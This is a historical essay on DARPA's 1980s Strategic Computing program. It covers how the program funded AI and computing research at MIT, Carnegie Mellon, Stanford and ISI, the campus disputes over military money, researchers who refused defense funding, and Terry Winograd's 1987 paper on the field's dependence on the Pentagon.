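# University AI research and military money under DARPA's Strategic Computing program

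## What Strategic Computing paid for at universities

Strategic Computing was a US military research program that ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. It aimed to build computers that could see, understand speech and reason well enough to be useful in combat. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) managed the program. DARPA is the Defense Department agency that pays outside researchers for high-risk technology work, and it divided the program's money among companies, universities and research institutes. Much of the university work took place at four institutions that already held DARPA contracts: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford University, and the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) of the University of Southern California.

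The fullest account is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. The two historians never got the complete access to agency records they had expected, and they found some of their best documents in the attics and garages of former DARPA employees.

### The laboratories DARPA already supported

President Eisenhower created the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Four years later it opened a computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which DARPA renamed the Information Science and Technology Office (ISTO) in 1986. IPTO's first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, began a lasting practice of giving large, multi-year contracts to a few universities with strong groups. The office called these laboratories "centers of excellence". Roland and Shiman count eight,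 but several soon dropped out, and most of the money went to a handful of places, notably MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

The contracts required very little in return. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Project MAC, a large DARPA-funded computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on artificial intelligence, with few specific objectives. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, one of the field's founders, recalled of the 1960s, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

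That freedom shrank in the 1970s. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required research funded by the Defense Department to relate directly to a military function. Its sponsor, Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, thought civilian agencies, especially the National Science Foundation, should pay for basic science. Roland and Shiman write that Congress repealed the provision a year later, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Larry Roberts, who directed IPTO at the time, recalled that his office began to base its requests to Congress for artificial intelligence funding on the work's possible impact and to leave out the theory.

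George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, pushed harder, demanding milestones and deliverables. He complained that artificial intelligence researchers expected "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". The effect is visible in the Pentagon's budget categories, which separate basic research for general knowledge (6.1) from exploratory development, or applied work toward military needs (6.2). All of IPTO's money in the 1960s was 6.1. The applied share rose to roughly 40 percent by the early 1970s and was 58 percent in the 1980 budget. University groups now had to name a use for their work and often set a date for it.

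*The University Role in Defense Research and Development*, a 1987 Department of Defense report to Congress, put the Pentagon's basic research money for universities, in computing and other fields, at $373 million in 1970 and $216 million in 1976, both in 1987 dollars. By 1983 it had risen to $410 million, so military money for campuses was already growing again when Strategic Computing began.

The Pentagon supplied only about 11 percent of all research and development money at American universities in 1986. But according to the National Research Council, DARPA provided most of the country's support for artificial intelligence research from the 1960s through the 1990s. A computer scientist who objected to military money therefore had far fewer other sources of funding than a biologist did.

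### The plan, the vote and the price

Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet's protocols, took over IPTO in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. He mainly wanted to restore basic research in university laboratories. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981, wanted results that industry could build and the armed services could use. Strategic Computing combined these two aims, which were never fully compatible.

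Kahn's part, which he called the technology base, was better chips, new kinds of computers, and artificial intelligence software for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning. The new computers were mostly parallel machines, in which many processors work on pieces of a problem at the same time. Cooper's part was three military applications, one for each service. The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle that could drive 50 kilometers across country on a reconnaissance mission. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", a computer assistant in the cockpit, and the Navy would get a system to help commanders manage a battle around an aircraft carrier.

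In the final version of the plan, the applications set the requirements for everything else. The vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when the conventional machines of the day managed 30 or 40 million. That required parallel computers, which required better chips. Kahn, by contrast, thought that funding good research in the underlying technologies would lead to uses nobody could yet specify. Roland and Shiman conclude that the plan never settled whether the applications were meant to drive the research or were "window dressing" for a program to build up the field.

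Because of this ambiguity, a university researcher working on machine vision could fairly describe the work as basic science, and a critic could just as fairly point to the vehicle it was meant for. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which formed over the use of computers in nuclear weapons systems, took the critic's view from the start.

Congress was easy to persuade. In 1981 Japan had announced the Fifth Generation, its own program for intelligent computers, and many legislators feared that American computer makers would lose out to Japanese competitors as American television makers had. Cooper later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private conversations on Capitol Hill, although he and Kahn thought Japan was well behind. President Reagan signed the appropriation that funded the program on 8 December 1983.

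Researchers were even easier to win over because DARPA funded Strategic Computing on top of IPTO's existing budget, so no laboratory had to lose a contract to make room for another's. When asked at a 1985 conference whether the program was working, one participant answered, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money." Many computer scientists doubted that the promised machines would arrive on schedule, but they saw exaggerated claims as DARPA's problem.

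DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated spending of about $600 million over the first five years. Roland and Shiman give a total of $1 billion for the whole decade. The two figures are compatible because they cover different periods, though spending soon fell behind the plan. DARPA had planned on $50 million in fiscal 1984 and $95 million in fiscal 1985, but the program received $49.1 million and $62.9 million, respectively.

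Many people at the time thought Strategic Computing was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, Reagan's missile-defense program. The two had separate budgets and, from 1984, separate offices, but they were easy to confuse. Reagan announced missile defense on 23 March 1983, DARPA presented Strategic Computing to Congress three weeks later, and Cooper says he named both. DARPA's plan also cited missile defense as an extreme case of a decision too fast for people to make. But Cooper did not believe that SDI would work. He moved about $300 million of missile-defense research from DARPA to the new SDI office, along with work on gallium arsenide chips, which withstand the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion better than silicon chips do. When automatic budget cuts hit the Pentagon in fiscal 1986, Reagan exempted SDI (Salisbury 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious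 Feats of AI*) but not Strategic Computing.

### What the four institutions did

Carnegie Mellon had the widest range of projects. H. T. Kung's group built Warp, a "systolic array", which is a row of processors that pass data from one to the next in step. The arrangement suits repetitive arithmetic on images and signals. DARPA was already paying for Kung's research before Strategic Computing began, and Intel used a later version of the design in its chips. The university's researchers also built NavLab, a van that steered itself using cameras, and Mach, an operating system that could run on machines with several processors. Others worked on speech recognition.

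MIT's best-known project was the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of very simple processors. Danny Hillis designed it as a student and took it into a start-up, Thinking Machines, which won one of the program's first contracts for new computer designs. MIT researchers also worked on speech. An earlier DARPA project at MIT had produced the LISP machine, a computer built for LISP, the programming language most artificial intelligence researchers used. Two companies grew out of that project, and DARPA was soon buying their machines for its other contractors.

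Stanford contributed expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a large set of rules. It was also strong in chip design, and its groups produced James Clark's Geometry Engine, a graphics chip that became the basis of Silicon Graphics, and John Hennessy's MIPS processors. Both relied on a DARPA chip-making service that predated Strategic Computing, so Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit.

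ISI ran that service, called MOSIS. A chip factory cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and even a single production run cost $50,000 to $60,000, far beyond a professor's budget, so MOSIS split each run among many researchers. They sent their designs to ISI over a computer network. ISI packed many designs onto one silicon wafer, hired a commercial factory to make it, then tested the chips, cut them apart and mailed them back, usually within about two months. A researcher's share could be as little as $258 for a single small chip. MOSIS began operating in January 1981, and Strategic Computing later absorbed it and paid for its growth. Users put more than 12,000 projects through it during the 1980s, many of them student exercises.

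ISI also bought computers for other DARPA contractors. Between 1984 and 1992 it bought more than $15 million worth, starting with 30 LISP machines for about $2.8 million. It negotiated discounts of 35 to 45 percent and charged a fee of about 2 percent. The government kept legal title, but in practice the machines stayed with the researchers. They did not stay useful for long, and by early 1986 researchers were asking for ordinary workstations, which could run the same software at a third or a quarter of the price. In a study of the purchases, the Good Science Project suggests that DARPA may have trusted the artificial intelligence community too much on where hardware was heading, even while other parts of the same program were making hardware cheaper. That seems fair, though the researchers did get machines they could use immediately.

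### Who got the money

Computer scientists outside the favored laboratories worried from the beginning that the new money would go to the same places as before. DARPA answered that there would be more work than the centers of excellence could handle, and that Cooper would insist on competitive bidding. In January 1984 he ordered competitive bidding for contracts whenever possible, and Congress passed a law to similar effect that year.

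The first year's results give the promise mixed support. Roland and Shiman count 39 research contracts in fiscal 1984, of which 15 went to universities, 16 to industry and 8 to government or private laboratories. Universities received 43 percent of the $49.1 million, or about $21 million, well above the 25 to 30 percent Kahn had proposed in a May 1983 draft. Their share was probably at its highest that year, because the plan left the expensive industrial work for later. Artificial intelligence, which attracted most of the program's publicity, accounted for only 13 percent of the first year's money.

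Open competition brought in proposals but had less effect on who won. The call for new computer designs drew 92 proposals, 34 of them from universities. DARPA awarded six contracts in that area in 1984. One went to Thinking Machines, formally a newcomer, but its design came directly from MIT. The other five went to projects that were already under way and known to DARPA, two of them at Carnegie Mellon and one at MIT. The call for expert systems drew 72 proposals, but none of them won the only contract awarded that year, which continued an existing project at General Electric.

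DARPA had never promised a competition for the most advanced artificial intelligence work. The plan provided for "directed selection" on the advice of leading people in the field, with heavy university involvement. Most of those people were at the centers of excellence. "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves," Newell said of the artificial intelligence elite. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, studied DARPA closely. After one of its meetings in 1980, he wrote a sixteen-page report for his colleagues, with a chart of where everyone with an MIT connection had sat at dinner.

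The new rules did limit the informal contact between program managers and researchers that the old system had relied on. Paul Losleben, who managed DARPA's chip research, complained that he had twice his former budget but was getting less done because he could no longer talk freely with the people he wanted to fund.

By May 1987 DARPA had committed $89.5 million to a single order for work at ISI, about half of it apparently from Strategic Computing. This is the largest sum that Roland and Shiman tie to one of the four institutions in these early years, but it overstates how concentrated the funding was, because a good deal of the money only passed through ISI. In one twelve-month period in 1987 and 1988, $6.8 million of the $9 million for MOSIS was spent on making chips, and university research and teaching had accounted for 89 percent of the service's use in 1986. Students and professors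 outside the favored laboratories could get a chip made on the same terms as a group at MIT, and those with Defense Department or National Science Foundation support paid nothing for it, though the big contracts for building new computers were much harder for outsiders to get.

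## Campus disputes and researchers who refused military money

The best-documented campus dispute over military money took place at MIT. In May 1985 the faculty set up the Ad Hoc Committee on the Military Presence at MIT under Carl Kaysen, an economist and former deputy national security adviser to President Kennedy. The physicist Herman Feshbach recalled in *Military Support and MIT* (1992) that professors were worried about what would happen to education at MIT as government research money moved "from the civilian to the military sector". Strategic Computing did not prompt the committee's creation.

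The military's share of federal research and development money rose from 50 percent in 1980 to 72 percent in 1986, according to John Tirman's June 1986 newspaper article *Pentagon Spending Casts a Shadow Over Academia*. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defense program, made concern about military money on campus more urgent. James Ionson, who ran SDI's science office, publicly described its grants to individual professors as grants to a "university consortium". The president of Caltech called this "manifestly false". MIT's president, Paul Gray, complained in his 1985 commencement address that SDI's managers were using universities as "political instruments".

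### What the Kaysen committee found

The committee's job was to collect facts for the faculty to discuss. Over nearly a year, it sent questionnaires to faculty and students and gathered figures on defense contracts. It issued its final report in May 1986. The completed questionnaires are still in MIT's archives, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Ad Hoc Committee on the Military Presence at MIT records*.

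Professors were more troubled by the conditions attached to the money than by the amount. They feared that the Pentagon would bar foreigners from its projects, require security clearances even for students, insist on reviewing papers before publication, or classify work after it was finished. Kaysen thought they were right to worry. He told Tirman that the defense agencies had once supported basic science and engineering broadly but now wanted "things functionally useful for defense purposes".

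A quarter of the MIT professors who answered the survey said the direction of their work had shifted, and the committee saw "some net shift away from basic science". But only 45 percent had answered, and people with strong views were probably more likely to do so, so the figure may not hold for the faculty as a whole. George Rathjens, a professor and former defense official, said his own work had shifted because military money was "a great temptation if you have graduate student assistants to support".

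Few of the students who replied felt well informed about MIT's military work, though two-thirds believed the institute had close ties to the military. About two-thirds also reported an "aversion" to working for the military. Some foreign students said MIT had excluded them from research opportunities, and most of them gave national security as the reason.

None of this was a demand that MIT give up the money, and Kaysen guessed that fewer than 20 percent of people there would want it to. A few days before the report came out, Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's research chief, offended even conservative professors by telling *Science* that he was not keen to fund places where someone spoke out against the Pentagon's aims, "even for basic research".

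### How dependent MIT was

In April 1986, while the committee was finishing its work, about 150 people rallied at MIT's main entrance against military research. According to their flyer, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *150 Protest Military Research at MIT*, defense-funded research at MIT rose 153 percent, from $15.2 million in 1979 to $38.5 million in 1985. The committee reported that the Pentagon's share of campus research money had gone from 16 percent to 16.8 percent in the last year. These figures can both be true, because the flyer gave dollar amounts over six years and the committee gave a share of the total over one year.

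Inflation accounts for part of the difference. US consumer prices rose by about 48 percent between 1979 and 1985, so $15.2 million in 1979 was worth about $22.5 million in 1985 dollars. That leaves a real increase of about 71 percent.

The rest of MIT's research was growing too. If $38.5 million was 16 percent of the total in 1985, the total was about $240 million. Feshbach gives the Pentagon's share in 1980 as 12 percent. Applying that to 1979 gives a total of about $127 million. The protesters' increase then breaks down roughly like this:

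1.48 (prices) × 1.28 (real growth in all research) × 1.33 (the Pentagon's larger share) ≈ 2.5

Only the 1.33 represents a shift toward the military. Most of the rise had already happened by 1984, so comparing only the last two years doesn't show it. The protesters started counting near the low point. In fiscal 1970 the Pentagon had supplied 27 percent of MIT's research money, so MIT as a whole depended on the military much less in 1986 than it had during the Vietnam War.

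These figures exclude Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT managed off campus, mainly for the Air Force and Army. Its $240 million budget was almost as large as the $260 million for all research on campus in 1986. Including it would raise the military share of MIT's research to around half or more. The Kaysen committee left Lincoln out, which is defensible in a study of education because Lincoln had little daily contact with professors or students.

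The university-wide share was a poor measure of the Pentagon's role in computer science. In 1984 the Pentagon paid for 36 percent of MIT's engineering research, but a far higher share of the research at the two main computing laboratories. The table compares the 1984 shares with those for 1991, which come from *'Openness' Needed in MIT Research*, MIT News' 1992 summary of a later faculty report.

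| | Defense share, 1984 | Defense share, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| All MIT campus research | 17% | 16% |
| Laboratory for Computer Science | 71% | 59% |
| Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | 64% | 81% |

The university's share barely changed, while one laboratory's rose and the other's fell. It is harder to tell from MIT's figures how long the AI laboratory had depended on defense money. Feshbach's table shows it receiving none in fiscal 1980, which is hard to believe because DARPA had supported the laboratory for years.

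MIT's two computing laboratories relied far more on military money than the university as a whole did. In fiscal 1990 they spent $23.2 million on research, about 7.5 percent of MIT's total of $310.7 million, but they received $16.6 million from the Pentagon, almost a third of all the defense money on campus. The Pentagon supplied about a sixth of MIT's research money that year and more than four-fifths of the AI laboratory's.

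Harvard's defense grants more than doubled in a single year, from $5 million to $11 million, but still made up only 7 percent of its research funding, Yoo reported in *Pentagon Research Doubles at Harvard* in 1987. The National Institutes of Health alone gave Harvard $88 million. Lewis Branscomb, a Harvard professor and former chief scientist at IBM, said he saw no problem unless the Pentagon's share passed 10 percent. The Pentagon's share at MIT as a whole was well above Branscomb's limit, and at MIT's AI laboratory it was eight times that limit by 1991.

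Even departments with other sources of money could find it hard to refuse military funds. The biologist Jonathan King described a case at MIT in *Science and the Military*, an early 1988 special issue of the activist magazine *Science for the People*. MIT's administration had suggested that a new undergraduate program in biotechnology apply to the Navy for funds. The biology faculty had not taken military money for teaching before, and after several hours of debate it voted against applying. Supporters of the application asked for a second meeting, where the department's chairman warned that a refusal would displease the administration and hurt the next year's budget. The faculty then reversed its vote. King opposed the application, so this is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the pressure came from MIT rather than the Pentagon.

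### What MIT did about it

The Kaysen committee left policy to a successor committee, which President Gray appointed in the spring of 1986. The new committee had three chairmen, the last of whom was Feshbach, and did not report until 1992. Some members thought defense research compromised the university's duty to improve the human condition. Others had no objection as long as the science was good, or believed universities should contribute to national defense.

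They managed to agree that every department and laboratory should publish who paid for its research and explain how that fitted its goals, and that letters appointing research assistants should state which agency was paying and why. Feshbach credits these ideas to the Kaysen committee. The 1992 report also called for regular outside reviews of the major laboratories and urged MIT to find money of its own for work that no sponsor wanted.

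The report warned that heavily funded laboratories were "vulnerable to changes in DOD support", but its published recommendations did not cap defense money for the university or for any one laboratory. A student who learned from an appointment letter that DARPA was paying would still have to find another sponsor or laboratory to avoid it. Student activists had asked for something stronger, a guarantee that nobody would lose funding for refusing military work.

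### Refusing the conditions

Some faculties turned the Pentagon down over its terms. In 1981 DARPA asked university groups that designed advanced chips to keep non-citizens, especially professors visiting for a year, away from their research equipment. Caltech agreed, but the faculties at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT refused, according to a 1986 account by Clark Thompson, a Berkeley computer scientist who argued that the military had too much control over his field.

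DARPA continued to fund the three faculties, which suggests that the leading departments had some bargaining power, at least when several of them refused together. DARPA needed them too, since few other places could do the work.

Resistance was weaker when the restriction came as a clause in an individual contract. Thompson believed DARPA first enforced pre-publication review under Strategic Computing. Researchers had to submit papers 30, 60 or 90 days before publication. In August 1985 SDI's director went further, saying university researchers could publish only after his officials had checked whether the subject matter was sensitive. Some professors became more cautious than the rules required. Thompson tells of one who would not send a student's dissertation to Czechoslovakia for fear of offending his sponsor, even though the report was marked "distribution unlimited".

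MIT allowed no classified research on campus in the 1980s, and its 2002 faculty report, *In the Public Interest*, recommended keeping that policy.

### Carnegie Mellon and ISI

Carnegie Mellon took on a much more openly military project. In 1985 it won a five-year, $103 million Defense Department contract, separate from Strategic Computing, to run the Software Engineering Institute. The institute's stated purpose was to move new technology "out of the laboratory and into military systems more quickly". The contract was worth about $20 million a year, more than MIT's two computing laboratories together received from the Pentagon in fiscal 1990.

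Greg LeRoy, who ran a public interest group in Houston, attacked the institute in Science for the People. He complained that it had taken four of its executives from the university's computer science department, and argued that centers like it let universities get around their own rules against secret work. He said a center could accept a military program, keep the classified part and pass the rest to a campus. He based this on an interview with an official at a Texas research center, which shows how the practice could work but not that it happened in Pittsburgh.

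There is little record of organized opposition at Carnegie Mellon, and nothing comparable to MIT's committees. There is even less for ISI, perhaps because it was a research institute that depended on contracts and had no large student body to hold a rally. The lack of records doesn't prove that everyone at either place was content.

### Refusing Star Wars money

The largest refusal of the decade targeted only SDI. In the summer of 1985, John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, and Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By early 1988 more than 7,000 American scientists and engineers had signed, including 57 percent of the faculty in the 20 top-ranked physics departments. Many signers thought the missile shield could not work. Others expected it to speed up the arms race, or did not want their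 names to lend it credibility.

By the April 1986 rally at MIT, more than 550 students and faculty there had signed a pledge against SDI work. Hundreds of students walked through the rally on their way to class, and two supporters of missile defense staged their own protest, one of them dressed as a Soviet missile. Stanford also had a pledge. Hartwig and Johnson (2013), in *Guide to the Terry Allen Winograd Papers*, list a folder on it among the files of Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, but the catalog doesn't give its terms or the number of signers.

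Most signers gave up fairly little by taking the pledge. They agreed to forgo SDI money, which was a new source of funding, but the pledge did not cover other Pentagon funding. An AI researcher could sign it and keep a Strategic Computing contract. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories were in a harder position, since refusing an assignment could mean quitting. More than 2,100 of them instead signed a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

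In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, resigned from a Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. He had worked on computer-controlled weapons and had concluded that nobody could build a missile shield that people could trust. A researcher could agree with him about the shield without objecting to military work in general.

The boycott's effect is hard to determine. An SDI spokesman said in 1987 that there had been "absolutely no impact", but the program's director had admitted a year earlier that the opponents' campaign was "having a lot of impact". The online magazine Responsible Statecraft later credited the pledge with helping to weaken the program's mystique. The pledge did not keep SDI off campus. Science for the People's own figures show SDI money for universities rising from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in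 1986, adjusted for inflation, then falling to $101.3 million. If the pledge worked, it probably did so by giving doubtful members of Congress another reason to cut the budget.

### Refusing all military money

A smaller number of researchers refused all Pentagon money. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, had worked for 20 years on optical computing, which uses light to process information. As the military's interest in the subject grew, he left it for medical imaging. His money had come from the Air Force rather than SDI, and he said he could have drawn "a fine line" between the two but chose not to.

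Andy Ruina, who taught mechanics at Cornell, objected to the usual argument against SDI, that it would not work. Lots of weapons do work, he said, "which is all the more reason not to work on them". He took no defense money and said his stand could have severe consequences for his career. Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, went furthest. He had resigned from an Air Force grant years earlier when the Air Force would not tell him why it was interested in his work, and he later stopped teaching physics and engineering majors.

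The best-known case in artificial intelligence is Benjamin Kuipers. He did two years of civilian service as a conscientious objector before he took his doctorate at MIT in 1977 and worked in its AI laboratory. He then spent a year on a DARPA grant studying cognitive maps, the mental pictures people use to find their way around. In his essay "Why don't I take military funding?", he writes that the main interest in this work came from military agencies that wanted smarter cruise missiles. He decided that he did not want his life's work to contribute to war.

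Kuipers refuses military money even for harmless projects, which is what people find hardest to accept. Military agencies have funded a lot of useful civilian technology, including the early internet, and he agrees that some of the research they fund is "virtuous". But he told Trinity News, a Dublin student newspaper, that he sees his refusal as a testimony, which "has to be clear and visible to be useful". If he took money for a rescue robot but refused it for a missile, nobody else would know where he stood.

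According to Trinity News, the missile work Kuipers refused was the only funding open to him at the time, and he has since turned down some very tempting offers. He still had a distinguished career. He joined the University of Texas at Austin in 1985, became chairman of its computer science department in 1997 and later moved to the University of Michigan. So it was possible to succeed in AI without Pentagon money, at least for someone with a doctorate from MIT. His case is weak evidence of how refusing usually affected a career, however, because anyone who refused and then had to leave the field would be much harder to find.

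Another objection is that researchers who turn down military money still contribute to the military. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, in *Why I took military funding* (2016), accepts that a military-industrial complex exists and that universities are partly in it, because they train its employees and produce ideas it can use, whoever pays for the research. Ruina admitted much the same about himself, since he taught officer cadets and students who would go on to work for weapons makers. This is a good argument against refusing money to avoid complicity, but it has less force against Kuipers, who wants to send a message.

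Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who had marched against the Vietnam War at 15, thought a pacifist could do more good by talking to the military. In *My life as a NATO collaborator* (1989), he recalls telling an officer that some of the man's ideas were extremely dangerous. The officer replied that in that case he should come, because "if there are dangers, we want to make sure we know about them". This is a reason to advise the military, but it doesn't settle whether to build things for it.

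## Winograd's 1987 paper and the argument about dependence

Terry Winograd had received DARPA money himself. At MIT's AI laboratory in the late 1960s, he wrote SHRDLU, a program that took typed commands in English, moved colored blocks around a simulated tabletop and explained why it had done so. He joined Stanford in 1973 and recalled in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991) that he was involved in getting money from DARPA's computing office.

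Winograd's paper "Strategic Computing Research and the Universities" came out in 1987 as Stanford technical report STAN-CS-87-1160. He became president of CPSR that year and served until 1990. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), the paper was reprinted in 1989 on pages 18 to 32 of *Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing*, edited by Douglas Schuler and Jonathan Jacky. The book shares its name with a symposium that CPSR sponsored in Seattle in July 1987. In the call for papers, *Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing* (1987), Schuler asked for work on the sources of research funding, its effects and the alternatives. Winograd sat on the program committee.

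Winograd had already written about the subject in 1984, in "Some Thoughts on Military Funding", a three-page article for CPSR's newsletter. According to Hartwig and Johnson's list, his papers include separate folders on military funding at MIT and at Stanford.

In Vendelø's *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (2002), which a Danish researcher conducted in 2000 for a history of AI, Winograd says that large umbrella grants paid for Stanford's AI laboratory when he arrived. Individual projects had "a lot of latitude", and nobody had to justify them one by one, so he did not think military money had always come with tight instructions. He did not discuss the 1987 paper in the interview.

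Winograd also said that he joined CPSR because he feared nuclear war, and that this had nothing to do with his decision to leave AI. The two decisions are easy to link because in 1986 he and Fernando Flores published a book that attacked some of the field's basic assumptions. But he told Vendelø that CPSR was never concerned with whether AI theory was right or wrong.

### What CPSR objected to

CPSR started in 1981 as a mailing list at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Its co-founder Severo Ornstein had worked early in his career on SAGE, a military air-defense computer system. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes an early disagreement about how the group should argue. Lucy Suchman, another founder, asked whether members should say that the militarization of computing was wrong, or only that the weapons would not work. Brian Smith,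 the first president, wanted to stick to technical arguments, and CPSR mostly did so for several years.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman applied this approach to Strategic Computing in an assessment reprinted in Computers and People (1985). In its plan, DARPA promised machines that could adapt to "unanticipated enemy behavior in the field". The three replied that any computer system, with or without AI, can respond properly only to a limited range of situations. Battles are full of unforeseen situations, so DARPA was promising reliability where neither people nor machines could provide it. In a companion article they concluded that the military should not use such systems for decisions that could have devastating consequences.

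This is an objection to a use of computers. It would have been just as strong if Xerox or the National Science Foundation (NSF) had paid for the work, and it was no reason to turn down a DARPA grant for a speech program or a chip-design course. David Parnas, for example, rejected the missile shield but not defense work in general. Someone who objects instead to dependence on military money can accept that every project is harmless, and even that the weapons would work, but still think it unhealthy for a field to have one dominant customer with a military purpose.

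The assessment also raised the question of money, more briefly. It noted that DARPA meant to focus researchers on military objectives instead of letting them follow their own course, partly by funding goals closely tied to military needs. Finn and DuPont say CPSR opposed military funding of AI "uneasily", which is understandable, since many of the people it hoped to recruit depended on that funding.

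### Thompson's case

In the spring of 1986, Clark Thompson of Berkeley had made a detailed argument about military money. Winograd did not necessarily agree with all of it, but he was writing about the same problem.

Thompson began with the NSF's share of funding for basic research in academic computer science, which fell from 69 percent in 1976 to about 31 percent in 1985, well below the Pentagon's. A shorter version of his argument, *Military direction of academic CS research*, includes applied research and allows $25 million for industry, the states and other sources, a guess he made because exact figures did not exist. He concluded that military agencies now directed most academic research in the field.

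Winograd thought dependence on military money did four kinds of harm. Military projects were absorbing scarce people while universities had hundreds of unfilled posts, and a DARPA brochure predicted that the number of graduate students on its projects would double in each of the next two years. Secrecy rules threatened academic freedom. Research on the field's scientific foundations was underfunded. And computer scientists had stopped giving the country honest advice about big military programs because they depended on those programs for funding.

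Others made the economic version of this complaint. In a March 1984 article, Emma Rothschild, who taught at MIT, had used Strategic Computing as an example of misdirected economic policy. *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books* (Newman, 1984) brought her article to the attention of an online AI discussion group.

### Who paid

Thompson was probably right about 1985, but the trend is less certain. That year, DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI, and the Pentagon paid for most of the work at MIT's two computing laboratories.

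One problem is that Thompson compared 1985 with a year when the military had reduced its support for university research. Between 1970 and 1976, the Pentagon cut its basic research money for universities by about two-fifths after inflation. A comparison with the 1960s, when DARPA built up the leading laboratories, would show a much smaller reversal.

The 69 percent also covers only basic research. By the mid-1970s DARPA's computing office was paying for a large part of its work out of the applied budget, so the figure probably leaves out a good deal of the military money in university laboratories in 1976. If DARPA later moved some of that work back into the basic category, as Robert Kahn wanted, the NSF's share would have fallen without any change in the research itself.

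The NSF's spending may also have risen even as its share fell. The share fell by a factor of about 2.2 (69 ÷ 31), so the NSF spent more if total funding for basic research grew by more than that. The total was growing. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* reported on a study by a committee of theoretical computer scientists, which found a dramatic rise in federal support for the field with no sign of a slowdown. For the NSF's spending to keep up with inflation, the total would have had to grow roughly fourfold in nine years, since consumer prices rose by almost 90 percent.

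Thompson also estimated that well over half of all computer research in the United States, including industry's, had military goals. This is his weakest figure. He set the Pentagon's $10.5 billion for electronics and computing in 1985 against the $10.8 billion that the information technology industry spent in 1983, which he assumed was growing by 20 percent a year:

10.5 ÷ (10.5 + 10.8 × 1.2²) ≈ 40 percent

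To get from 40 percent to more than half, he had to assume that at least a sixth of industry's own research was aimed at military customers. He called this fraction "significant" but gave no number for it.

### Whether the money chose the topics

Thompson's funding figures show who paid for research but not who directed it, so he relied on examples to address direction. A single Defense Department grant had once supported work on AI, hardware, software and theory. Strategic Computing, he wrote, tied AI to hardware and left traditional software "in the lurch". Software experts had spent years on Ada, the Pentagon's programming language, and he expected SDI to take up their time next.

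His example from his own department is more complicated. Most of Berkeley's theorists had just taken a 15 percent cut in their NSF grant, and he read this as a message that even theorists must now apply to the Pentagon. But the NSF is a civilian agency. If the theorists changed their topics, they did so because civilian funding had shrunk, not because an officer had asked them to. Mathematicians had similar worries. That August, Richard Karp, a leading theorist at Berkeley, joined several of them for a panel discussion, which Browder, Chandra and colleagues published as *Forum on Military Funding of Mathematics*.

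James Suttle, who had helped run the Defense Department's research in Reagan's first term, told *Science for the People* that the department selected even basic research projects for their "potential relationship to the DOD mission". A successful basic project often led to an applied one that tested the idea in a military device. Glantz and Albers (1974) had made much the same argument a decade earlier in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, where they said that the Pentagon planned its university research intelligently, to meet needs it expected to have later.

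John McCarthy, who built up Stanford's AI laboratory, saw it very differently. He wrote a first version of *Basic Science and Basic Technology* (1989) in 1971, during the fight over the Mansfield Amendment, so it is not a reply to Thompson or Winograd, though its argument counters both of theirs. He argued that the military supported pure research because it depended on the advice of senior scientists, who pushed their own goals while they helped with its problems. He called the arrangement "partly a swindle" and partly payment for that help. If he was right, the scientists set at least some of the direction of the research.

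Both accounts can be true, because a sponsor can choose which field to fund and still leave the researchers in it alone. A vision researcher with a five-year contract could follow her own ideas while her department hired more people in vision and fewer in programming languages. Winograd said in 2000 that a good research topic needs an interesting problem, the right moment and money, which implies that funding shapes a field even when the sponsor gives no orders.

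The evidence for this kind of influence in the 1980s is fairly good, but there is no measure of what computer scientists would have done with civilian money. Many of them wanted to work on vision and speech anyway, and people from the leading laboratories had helped draw up DARPA's agenda.

### Whether it silenced criticism

Thompson thought computer scientists had a good selfish reason to keep quiet. They knew that programs like Strategic Computing would almost certainly not deliver what DARPA had promised Congress. But the programs would produce some science, some military benefit and a lot of funding. Criticizing them would hurt the field, at least in the short run, so a researcher could "rationally support any major R&D initiative".

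This fits the cheerful attitude of many researchers toward Strategic Computing. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky (2023) looks back on a chapter he wrote about the program in 1987 and accuses the computer scientists who defended it of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". But Jacky opposed the program, and others may have defended it because they believed in it. Some of Ornstein's colleagues at PARC supported it even though Xerox, not DARPA, paid their salaries.

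Where the critics worked is better evidence for Thompson. Finn and DuPont report that PARC was known for letting people do computing research without pressure to apply to DARPA. Its managers did not support CPSR, but they did not threaten its members. This is probably part of why the group formed there. CPSR and its members fared worse elsewhere. One major computing conference refused the group a booth, and some members lost opportunities because military funding was so widespread.

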